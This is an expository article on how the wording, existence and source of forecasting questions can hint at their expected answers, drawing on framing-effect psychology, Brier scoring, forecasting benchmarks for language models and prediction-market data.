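# How the framing of a forecasting question gives away its expected answer

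## What a forecasting question contains and how it can give away an answer

A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event that has not happened yet. Intelligence agencies put such questions to panels of volunteers, websites put them to the public, survey researchers send them to experts, and computer scientists use them to test language models. Whoever writes the question chooses its wording, deadline, possible answers and explanatory text, which together make up its framing. These choices can change a forecaster's answer even when they leave the event unchanged. A forecaster may treat any of them as a cue, which is a feature of the question used to infer something about the answer.

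### The parts of a question

In November 2018 Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, asked whether the Cavendish, the banana variety that dominates world trade, would "account for less than 50% of banana exports worldwide" before 2035. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reprints the question's entry with every field labelled. The ForecastBench test scores language models on a regularly renewed set of such questions.

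The event is the Cavendish's share falling below half, and the deadline is the end of 2034. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Here the answer is Yes if the share drops below 50% in any year from 2018 to 2034. Someone who read only the title could miss that one year is enough. The answer format is a probability of Yes, though other questions offer several options or a numerical range. The source is the person or body that asks the question, in this case a Metaculus author. The entry also includes a paragraph of background and the crowd's forecast, which was 48% in July 2024.

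In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to keep a neutral tone and leave little room for argument about the outcome. Its "clairvoyance test", which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is that a person who could see the future should be able to tell definitively whether the event met the criteria. A question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings does much better on this test than "Will the US decline as a world power?" But Metaculus also wants writers to explain why a question matters, and recommends quoting predictions by public figures to do this. It is hard for writers to follow that advice without showing what they find plausible.

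In the banana entry, for example, the background describes how a fungus destroyed the previous export variety, adds that a related fungus is "ravaging more and more plantations" of Cavendish, and raises the concern that the public may reject a genetically modified cure. The page's URL shortens the question to "cavendish bananas collapse by 2035". The word "collapse" is evidence about the author rather than about bananas, so a forecaster has to weigh it separately from the facts about the fungus.

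### Scoring probability forecasts

A forecaster who answers 90% is betting that events of this sort happen about nine times in ten. One outcome can hardly confirm or refute that, so researchers score many forecasts together. Their usual measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance between the forecast and what happened. For a Yes/No question, with *p* the forecast probability of Yes and *y* equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

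Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. One question in a 2011 forecasting tournament was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. He resigned that November, so a forecast of 90% scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If he had stayed, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original version also adds the squared error on No, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. Recent work on language models mostly uses the single-term version.

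Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than *q*, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second term is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot remove by changing the report.

That second term also explains why base rates matter. A base rate is the share of similar questions or events that turn out Yes. It was 15% in the 500 questions that *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) samples from four forecasting platforms. Someone who answered 15% to all 500 without reading any of them would score 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, roughly half the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A good score can therefore reflect the mix of questions more than the forecaster's skill.

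Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a particular probability happen about that often, so that events given 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A second forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else, looks worse calibrated because one in five of the front-runners wins rather than the forecast one in ten. The Brier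 score, on which lower is better, still favours the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

Some people are persistently good at forecasting. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the tournament that included the Berlusconi question, which was sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They put the top 2% of performers from the first year in elite teams for the second. These "superforecasters" beat every other group by a wide margin. They did not slip back toward the average, as they should have if luck had made them the leaders.

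Language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text, now compete with human forecasters. Karger and colleagues found that in 2024 superforecasters scored 0.096 on ForecastBench questions and the best model 0.122, where lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark by July 2026, although the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) covers a Metaculus tournament with fresh human forecasts, in which ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). When results are this close, a cue that only one side picks up could decide which side comes out ahead.

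A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the latest text in its training data. Testers use it to tell forecasting from remembering, but it is less reliable than it looks, and the model's release date is a safer limit. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting.

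### What the asker expects and what has already happened

A question can give away two different things. One is the expected answer, the outcome that the asker seems to think likely. The banana entry gives this away. Its author could not know in 2018 how exports would look in 2034, so a reader can learn at most the author's opinion and the knowledge behind it.

The outcome itself can also shape a question when someone writes or selects it after the event. Researchers do this in backtesting, where they score a forecaster on past events while trying to withhold later information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. If a tester in 2025 includes this among questions with known answers, its inclusion, rather than its wording, reveals that the answer is No, because nobody could have confirmed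 a Yes by then.

A question's details can give away its outcome. A question in one dataset built from news reports asks whether, in early November 2024, someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. No one would think to ask this beforehand, so a reader who knows that the questions come from the news can answer Yes without knowing anything about Detroit.

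A question leaks its answer most obviously when its background or resolution criteria contain it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model receives the question and its answer, looks for the answer in the surrounding text, and replaces it with a generic fake answer. The model is instructed to leave Yes/No questions unchanged, so the filter would not alter the Detroit question.

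### The odds rule

One rule covers all of these cases:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(question put this way | Yes) / P(question put this way | No)

Odds are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The prior odds are the odds the forecaster would give the event without the cue, and the posterior odds are the odds the forecaster should give it after noticing the cue. The fraction is how often the question would appear in this form if the event will happen, divided by how often it would appear in this form if the event won't.

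Suppose the prior is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a question in this form is three times as likely to appear when the event will happen as when it won't. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 25%. If the form were instead three times as likely when the event *won't* happen, the odds would fall to 1 to 27, just under 4%. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast at 10%, so the forecaster should ignore the cue, however striking it looks. Because only the ratio matters, a phrase that appears in three per thousand questions that resolve Yes and one per thousand that resolve No shifts the forecast as much as a phrase that appears in 60% and 20%.

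For the question about the Queen, the ratio is zero because the question could not have been in the 2025 set if the answer were Yes. The probability of Yes is therefore zero, whatever the prior. For the Detroit question, the ratio is very large. Even if the prior were one in a million, a ratio of ten million would bring the probability to about 91%.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie use the same reasoning against a long-standing assumption in the psychology of decisions, that rational people must respond identically to logically equivalent descriptions. "20% of patients die within five years" and "80% survive" are true in the same circumstances. But a listener also learns which wording the speaker chose, and if speakers choose the first wording more often under some condition, hearing it makes that condition more probable. Two wordings are "information equivalent" only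 if the choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision. In a forecasting question, the relevant condition is that the event will happen, and information equivalence means a ratio of 1 for either wording.

The rule concerns the event, but most wording reflects what the asker expects, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asker uses alarming language 60% of the time when expecting Yes and 20% of the time when expecting No. Alarming language then triples the odds that the asker expects Yes. Suppose also that the asker expects Yes ahead of 80% of the events that happen and 30% of those that don't. Alarming language will then precede 52% of Yes outcomes and 32% of No outcomes, a ratio of about 1.6, which raises a 10% prior to only 15%. If the asker's expectations were no better than coin tosses, the ratio would be 1, and readers could still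 see what the asker expected but would learn nothing about the event from it.

A cue is valid if it occurs more often with one outcome than with the other. It misleads when a forecaster gives it a weight that its likelihood ratio does not justify, often by counting the same evidence twice. For example, forecasters who have already taken reports of the banana fungus into account should barely change their forecast on learning that the question's author is worried about it too, because the worry probably comes from the same reports.

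### Using a cue and being measured through it

Someone who wants the best possible forecast should use every valid cue. Under the Brier score, following a worthless cue from 10% up to 25% adds (0.25 − 0.10)² = 0.0225 to the expected score, and staying at 10% when the cue warrants 25% adds the same amount. If a forecaster made either error on every question, their average score would worsen by nearly as much as the gap between superforecasters and the best model in 2024.

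Even a valid cue is a problem for someone who wants to measure the forecaster's skill. Karger and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions from prediction platforms, with and without the crowd's current forecast in the prompt. Seeing the crowd's forecast improved the model's score from 0.133 to 0.107 (lower is better). The improvement is useful to someone who needs an accurate forecast, but a researcher who wants to know how well the model forecasts unaided should not use the better score, because it partly reflects other people's work.

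Framing cues raise the same difficulty, and they are harder to spot because nobody lists them as an input. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to predict answers from the text of questions alone. It was right more than 80% of the time on Yes/No questions generated from news reports, where guessing would give 50%. On questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, another forecasting site, its accuracy was 55% and 59%. A high score on the news-generated set could therefore come from picking up cues in how its questions were written.

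Questions put to human respondents are often meant to measure what they believe. Suppose the members of a panel privately give an event a 10% chance, read a question whose wording suggests that the asker takes the possibility seriously, and answer 25%. If the asker is well informed, 25% may well be the better forecast. But it overstates what the panel believed beforehand by a factor of two and a half, and an analyst who later cites it as independent support for the asker's view is counting that view twice.

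## What people infer from the asker's choice of words

The panel in the last example moves from 10% to 25% because its members treat the wording as a hint. People do the same in ordinary conversation, and the standard account of this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. He argued that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving about as much information as the occasion needs. If the literal words seem pointless by that standard, listeners look for a further meaning that would explain why the speaker said them.

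The questions "Will the treaty survive until 2030?" and "Will the treaty still be in force in 2030?" could have the same resolution criteria. But people seldom ask whether something will survive unless it is under threat, so a reader of the first question infers that the treaty is in trouble, or at least that the asker thinks so.

In *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) tested Grice's rule that speakers give as much detail as a listener needs to pick out an object, and no more. They found that speakers gave too much detail almost a third of the time. An asker may therefore include an apparently unnecessary detail in a forecasting question out of habit, rather than as a hint about the answer.

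The inference can work even without Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperative. Sher and McKenzie's reasoning implies that if people use "survive" more often about treaties in trouble, the word is evidence that a treaty is in trouble, whether or not the asker meant to convey anything.

### The presupposition in a "when" question

The question "When will the treaty collapse?" assumes that the treaty will collapse, rather than just hinting at it. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) gives the example "Federico regrets missing the shot", which makes sense only if Federico missed. The negated sentence, "Federico doesn't regret missing the shot", also implies that he missed. Similarly, anyone who answers the treaty question with a date accepts that the treaty will collapse.

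This creates a problem for a respondent who doubts the premise. Suppose she gives the treaty a 40% chance of ever collapsing and thinks that a collapse, if it comes, is as likely before 2035 as after. She then has no year by which she thinks collapse is more likely than not. She can reject the question, or she can answer a different one and say "2035", meaning the midpoint if the treaty collapses at all. An analyst who reads that answer as a 50% chance of collapse by 2035 will be badly wrong, because she puts the chance at 20%.

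Adding "if ever" after "when" removes the assumption that the event will happen. Speakers can cancel softer hints just as easily. Fisher points out that saying a basketball player "missed 40% of his shots" suggests he played poorly, and that the speaker can add "but that was a pretty low proportion" without contradiction.

### Half full and half empty

In 2003 the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested whether a speaker's wording reveals what they are comparing things with. They first asked participants to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a Joyful Public Speaking blog post about the experiment, reports that 88% chose "half full" if the cup had been empty before, and only 31% if it had been full. Speakers used the earlier level as a reference point and tended to name whichever quantity had grown.

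McKenzie and Nelson then turned to listeners. Participants read about a woman called Mary who leaves her kitchen and returns to find that the contents of her glass have changed. She describes the glass, and participants choose whether it was more likely full or empty before. Fisher reports the share who said full:

| Amount now in the glass | After a "full" description | After an "empty" description |
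|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

Listeners were more likely to infer that the glass had started full when Mary used the word "empty", though the gap in the bottom row was not statistically significant. Those who heard "half empty" strongly favored a full start, while those who heard "half full" were evenly split. Fisher suggests that "empty" is the less usual word and so conveys more. The speakers' choices are consistent with this. If the glass was equally likely to have started full or empty, hearing "half full" should multiply the odds of an empty start by 88/31, or 2.8, and hearing "half empty" should multiply the odds of a full start by 69/12, or nearly 6.

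Sher and McKenzie found the same habit where neither description sounds better than the other. Their participants rolled a six-sided die six times. Some dice had five black sides and one white, others had five white and one black, and the researchers had secretly weighted them. Three blacks in six rolls is a lot for a die with one black side. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants with that die reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides.

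In another of their experiments, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one, and were told to pour water from one into the other and set either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. They chose the originally full glass more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Their questionnaire answers indicated that they did not know the experiment was about wording.

Speakers can be equally unaware that a reference point affects their wording. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, gave 200 Japanese adults the glass problem. When the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had started full. Of those whose choice fitted the reference-point pattern, 47% gave the earlier level as their reason. In a second experiment, 150 people estimated the water in a picture of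 a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then described a different picture of a half-filled one. The first picture still affected their choice, with 52% choosing "half full" after the nearly empty glass and 33% after the nearly full one, but none of those who followed the pattern mentioned that picture. Someone who writes a forecasting question could likewise reveal what they think is normal without intending to.

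The Japanese figures also show that a cue's strength depends on who is speaking. Most people in both of Honda's original groups preferred "half empty", so hearing it multiplies the odds of a full start by only 79/60, or about 1.3, compared with nearly 6 in the American data. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* adds that speakers prefer to name the larger part of a whole, whatever its history. A reader who doesn't know an asker's habits therefore has to give the cue less weight.

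### Whether framing effects are irrational

Psychologists long treated such shifts as errors. In the 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that rational choice requires description invariance, the principle that the same problem should get the same answer however it is described. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* quotes them calling this "an essential condition for a theory of choice that claims normative status". Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people violate it so reliably that no theory could describe both how people choose and how they ought to.

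In a well-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, most people take the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people take the gamble.

Sher and McKenzie object that the choice of description is itself information. This makes the disagreement partly a factual one about whether people's judgments shift because they infer something from the wording or because a pleasant word simply makes things look better.

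In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of what people infer from it by giving people the inference without the wording. Their 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. Students in one group read that a player with an unusual record either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%", then rated his value from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed", which is the usual framing effect.

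A second group read the same sentences but were asked about the typical player's record. After reading "made", they estimated that the typical player made 42% of shots, and after reading "missed", they estimated 49%. So "missed" suggested that other players were better.

Each of these estimates then went to a member of a third group. Everyone in this group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so only the estimate of the typical player varied. They rated the player 5.50 on average if the estimate they received came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

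The inference alone reproduced a gap of 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 for the wording itself. In standard deviations of people's ratings, the gap was about half as large (0.40 compared with 0.81). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so inference might explain all of the ordinary effect or much less than half of it. People may also give more weight to an explicit number than to a vague impression drawn from a word. The second group's shift was statistically significant only when Leong and colleagues excluded eight students who had repeated the player's own record. With those students included, it narrowly missed the conventional threshold (p = 0.065).

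Their second experiment tested whether knowledge weakens the effect, as it should if people rely on wording when they lack other information. The 364 online participants rated a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, then took a six-question quiz on professional basketball. Only six of the 122 players in the professional league that season made less than 60%, so a fan would know that this player was poor under either wording. The predicted framing effect fell from 2.27 points for people with no correct answers to 0.56 for those with six. On a medical problem, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the effect hardly changed (2.46 against 2.38).

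This pattern is hard to explain if "made" merely sounds nicer than "missed", because it sounds just as nice to a fan. However, in an unplanned analysis, Leong and colleagues found the pattern only among women, while men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

Tversky and Kahneman's position is strongest on the disease problem. They showed some people both versions and discussed the inconsistency with them. Many still wanted to choose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to gamble when they were described as deaths, though they also wanted to be consistent. People who have seen both descriptions can't learn anything from which one the asker used, so inference can't easily explain a preference that persists.

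Even in the disease problem, a speaker's wording may leak information about which option they prefer. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of the options, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener who hears "saved" therefore has some reason to think the speaker favours certainty. But Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary and say they do not know whether leaked information matters much in such problems.

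The two versions of the disease problem also may not be equivalent. The certain option mentions the 200 people saved but leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that stating the missing outcome radically changes the effect. Fisher notes evidence from the psychologist David Mandel that the effect depends on people reading "200" as "at least 200", although other researchers have failed to confirm this. If people do read it that way, the "saved" version means that at least 200 people survive, while the "die" version means that at least 400 die, so the two describe different outcomes.

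On present evidence, inference from wording explains a substantial part of the framing effect when someone describes a single proportion, such as a success rate. How much it explains in choices between gambles is unknown, and some of the inconsistency there looks like real error. Forecasting questions are closer to the first case because they usually concern one event and its probability.

### Asking for the chance of an event and of its opposite

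Forecasts allow a stricter test than ratings of basketball players, because the chances that an event will and won't happen must total 100%. A researcher can ask one group for the chance that a treaty collapses by 2030 and another group for the chance that it survives, then add the average answers. A total other than 100% is not necessarily irrational.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all treaties like this one collapse. Askers use the "collapse" wording for 60% of the treaties that will collapse and 40% of those that will survive, and the "survive" wording for the rest. By the odds rule, readers asked whether the treaty will collapse should answer 60%, and readers asked whether it will survive should also answer 60%. The two groups' average answers total 120%, although every reader has reasoned correctly from the wording they saw. If the 60% and 40% were swapped, so that askers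 used "survive" mostly for treaties that will collapse, both groups should answer 40% and the total would be 80%.

A total above 100% therefore suggests that readers take the wording as a sign that the named outcome is likely, while a total below 100% suggests that they take it as a sign of doubt. By Grice's reasoning, "survive" should produce a total below 100%.

When one person answers both questions together, however, neither wording is a hint, because the person has seen both. The two answers should total 100%, and if they don't, the forecaster is incoherent in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Only this version of the test can show an error in reasoning. The version with separate groups shows how far the wording moves people's answers, which is what someone reading a survey result needs to know.

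The basketball study comes close to the version with separate groups. On average, students who read "made" estimated that the typical player makes 42.1% of shots, and students who read "missed" estimated that the typical player misses 51.0%. These add up to 93.1%, about seven points short of 100%. The students were estimating a present frequency rather than making a forecast, and the wording changed both in the description of the player and in the blank they filled in, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to either change alone. Still, the typical player's record is a base rate, and forecasters often start from one. If wording shifts a forecaster's base rate by seven points, the forecast can move too, even if the forecaster pays no further attention to the wording.

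### How far the results carry over to expert forecasters

None of these experiments scored answers against real outcomes. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers who read a few lines of text and could not look anything up. A forecaster in a tournament can search for base rates, revise the answer over weeks and lose points for being wrong.

Knowing the quantity in question should help people resist the wording. Basketball fans resisted it because they knew how often professionals make free throws. General expertise offers less protection. UX Tigers, a website about user research, summarises a 1982 study in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers gave the results as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, and when they gave them as death rates, 44% did. Leong and colleagues suggest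 that such scenarios contain too little context for doctors to apply what they know.

By the same reasoning, an economist asked whether inflation will exceed 3% next year should barely react to the phrasing, because economists know inflation's past record. If asked about the first use of a new kind of sanction, the same economist has no record to consult and is in much the same position as the students.

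Motivation is less likely to remove the effect, because careful readers pick up more from wording than careless ones do. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) describe a common suggestion that framing effects come from inattention, in which case people with something at stake should mostly avoid them. The findings of Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* fit poorly with this. In two experiments with 1,593 Americans, they studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally claims equality but makes boys the standard. People who were better at working out what a speaker's phrasing implies were more likely to end up favouring the group that served as the standard.

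Careful readers can also reject what the wording implies. In the first experiment, 29% of participants did not name the comparison as an influence. Among them, 77% judged boys naturally better at maths when boys were the standard, and 35% did when girls were. Among those who did name it, the shares were 51% and 29%. This awareness reduced the effect only when the sentence invoked a stereotype that people had reason to distrust. When there was no such stereotype, people who named the comparison were swayed as much as the others. A forecaster who knows that an asker has an agenda might discount the phrasing in the same way, but has little reason to do so when the asker seems neutral.

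What people can infer from the wording depends largely on the asker's motives. Sher and McKenzie told participants to persuade a listener to take the certain option in the disease problem, and the participants more often picked the "saved" wording. Phrasing chosen to persuade is evidence of what the asker wants, and perhaps of nothing else. Phrasing from a fixed template is weaker evidence still, because nobody chose it with the event in mind.

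Good forecasters should therefore react less to the asker's wording than students do when they know the base rate. When they don't know it and the asker is well informed, they have reason to react. Being scored won't teach them to ignore the wording in those cases, because using valid cues improves their scores.

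## What the existence and source of a question reveal

A question's existence, like its wording, is evidence about its answer, because people rarely write questions about events that seem impossible. But writers also favour dramatic events, such as coups and bank failures, and most of these don't happen by the deadline.

The odds rule shows how the two habits change a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of the world's 200 countries will have a coup next year, so a country picked at random has a 2% chance. A forecasting site asks about 20 countries that look unstable, and three of the four coups happen in those 20. The site has asked about 75% of the countries that will have a coup and about 9% of the rest. The ratio of the unrounded shares is 8.6, and multiplying the odds by it raises the forecast for a country on the list from 2% to 15%.

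Another forecaster starts at 40%, because 400 of the site's 1,000 questions turn out Yes. Three of those 400 are about coups, as are 17 of the 600 that turn out No. A question that turns out Yes is therefore only about a quarter as likely to be about a coup as one that turns out No, which lowers the forecast to 15%. Both forecasters reach the same figure, the first by raising the worldwide rate of coups because the site asked the question, and the second by lowering the site's usual rate of Yes because the question is about a coup.

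The existence of a question is informative only if somebody chose the event. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, count 7.4 million questions with at least one trade on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. Software generated 87% of these by combining outcomes, such as a football team winning and the total score passing 47.5 points. A forecaster learns nothing about the game from the existence of that question, because the software generates the other combinations too.

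A writer with poor judgment also weakens the cue. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (2025), Ryan Adler, who writes questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes having four chatbots draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT's questions tended to be about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. A reader who took these questions as a sign that such action was plausible would overestimate its probability.

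### How often questions turn out Yes

Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay $1 if the answer is Yes, and others that pay $1 if it is No. A Yes price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% forecast. Manifold works similarly with play money, and Metaculus has no trading.

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 Manifold questions that people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, with 6,272 questions by other users about outside events. Bartlett and O'Hara separated Kalshi questions about a single company or person from those about the economy and financial markets. The Metaculus figures are older and rougher. Dubrawski, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them from a chat message by Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus, apparently written in July 2020.

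| Questions | Share that turned out Yes |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, historical average | about 30% |
| Metaculus, from March to July, apparently 2020 | 54% |
| Kalshi, one company or person | 30.9% |
| Kalshi, economy and financial markets | 38.4% |
| Manifold, outside events | 41.9% |
| Manifold, the asker's own future | 45.0% |
| Manifold, the asker's own future, unwanted outcome | 27.2% |

The Kalshi shares are weighted by number of trades, while the Manifold shares weight every question equally. All the shares are below half except for one period on Metaculus, when the pandemic was causing unusual events. Someone who had learned the old Metaculus average and answered 30% to every question in that period would have had a Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

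The way Polymarket groups its questions suggests how often its weather questions resolve Yes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, count 19,962 weather questions under 2,576 headings. If each heading covers one measurement, such as a day's high temperature, and each question under it covers one possible range, then only one question per heading can resolve Yes, and the share of Yes would be about 13%. This figure is estimated from the grouping, not counted from outcomes, and it doesn't extend to Polymarket's other topics.

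Repetition also lowers the share of questions that resolve Yes. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 199 questions about armed conflict on Kalshi and Polymarket that resolve daily or weekly. If a site posts a new question every week on whether one country will strike another that week, even a year with a single strike produces 51 Nos and one Yes.

The overall share of a platform's questions that resolve Yes is therefore a poor starting point for any particular question. It depends on how the platform divides events into questions and on which topics its users like. According to Pew Research Center (2026), politics makes up 4% of trading volume on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket. The share for similar questions on the same platform is a better guide, if the forecaster can find it.

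### Whether traders overpay for Yes

Traders on Manifold seem to know that outside events usually don't happen. Nine in ten questions about outside events opened at the default price of 50%. On the first day, human traders other than the asker pushed the price down by 4.5 percentage points on average. By the end, the average price was 42.8%, less than a point above the share of questions that resolved Yes.

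The evidence from Kalshi is less clear. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Yes contracts and their matching No contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, the favourite–longshot bias. The average return was about −20%, but that average weights 5-cent and 95-cent contracts equally. Before fees, traders as a group break even, since each loss is somebody else's gain.

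These results don't show a preference for Yes as such, because the cheap contracts include cheap Nos. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a line to the Yes contracts alone. With everything in cents, it is:

average profit on a Yes contract = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

A Yes contract bought at 10 cents loses 1.4 cents on average, and one bought at 90 cents gains 1.3 cents. The average profit is zero at 51 cents, very close to the 50 cents expected if traders overpaid for unlikely outcomes equally whether they were labeled Yes or No.

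Bartlett and O'Hara, whose data run to March 2026, do find a preference for Yes, but mainly in questions about one company or person. Examples include whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl and whether an executive will use a certain word on an earnings call. Yes was overpriced in these questions in every price range, and contracts priced at 40% to 49% turned out Yes only 37% of the time. The average overpricing was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for questions about the economy and financial markets. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi questions about what someone would say, in which Yes bets priced at 50% won about 40% of the time.

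The two studies are compatible. Bürgi and colleagues pooled all topics, and their data ended in April 2025. In Bartlett and O'Hara's data, customers had almost no tendency to end up on the losing side of questions about one company or person until late 2024. The tendency then grew steadily as trading boomed.

Neither study can establish whether the word "Yes" causes the overpricing. A trader who expects a celebrity to attend the Super Bowl buys Yes if the question is "Will she attend?" and No if it is "Will she stay away?" To separate the effect of the label from that of the event, the exchange would have to run both versions. Results from Manifold hint that the event matters. Traders there did not overprice questions about outcomes the asker wouldn't want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, even though Yes was the label for those too. But the difference between these and other personal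 questions was not statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how the data are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The loss was 6.3% when they weighted every contract equally, but cheap contracts gained 4.1% when they weighted every heading equally, regardless of how many contracts it contained. The poor returns came disproportionately from headings with many contracts. A forecaster who sees a price of 5% therefore has more reason to lower it if the option is one of thirty than if the question stands alone.

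### What always answering No would earn

Giving every event a 0% chance is a poor way to forecast. The resulting Brier score equals the share of questions that resolve Yes, which would be 0.42 for Manifold's outside events. Giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25, so always forecasting 0% does better only when fewer than a quarter of questions resolve Yes.

Whether betting on No is profitable depends on its price. Where Yes contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents win 37% of the time, No costs about 54 cents and is worth about 63, a return of roughly 16% before fees. On questions about the economy, the advantage is 0.2 cents, which is less than the fee on most trades. That fee can reach 1.75 cents for someone accepting another trader's offer.

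Bartlett and O'Hara calculated what would have happened to a trader who took the other side of every order to buy Yes on the company and personal questions. Over 14,988 questions, this trader would have made $9.91 million before fees, while traders who posted offers on both sides made $4.58 million. However, the Yes seller's profits varied more than three times as much from question to question as theirs, and the return relative to risk was a third lower. Every question in the Yes seller's worst fifth resolved Yes. On some of these, the buyers probably had information that other traders lacked, and a trader who always bets on No can't avoid taking the other side of their orders.

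### Who is asking

The asker's identity can affect answers even when the question stays the same. In 1999 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz had people read a newspaper account of a mass murder and explain why it happened. Some questionnaires had the letterhead "Institute for Personality Research", and others had "Institute for Social Research". People gave more explanations based on the killer's character when they saw the personality letterhead, and more based on circumstances when they saw the social one.

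This fits Grice's account of conversation, since the respondents told each institute what it would presumably find relevant. But it doesn't show that a letterhead would change a probability. Respondents can choose which of a murder's many causes to mention without changing their minds about any of them. A forecast is a single number, so if it changes with the letterhead, the respondent has either read the question differently or taken the sponsor's interest as evidence about the event.

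A sponsor's interest in an event should sometimes count as evidence that the event is likely. If a banking regulator asks whether a particular bank will fail this year, it may have seen the bank's accounts. The same question from a betting site may mean only that the bank is in the news. Many sponsors fall between these two cases. Metaculus' *FAQ* mentions partnerships with nonprofits, university researchers and companies, and a partner may ask about an event because it would matter to its work rather than because it thinks the event is likely.

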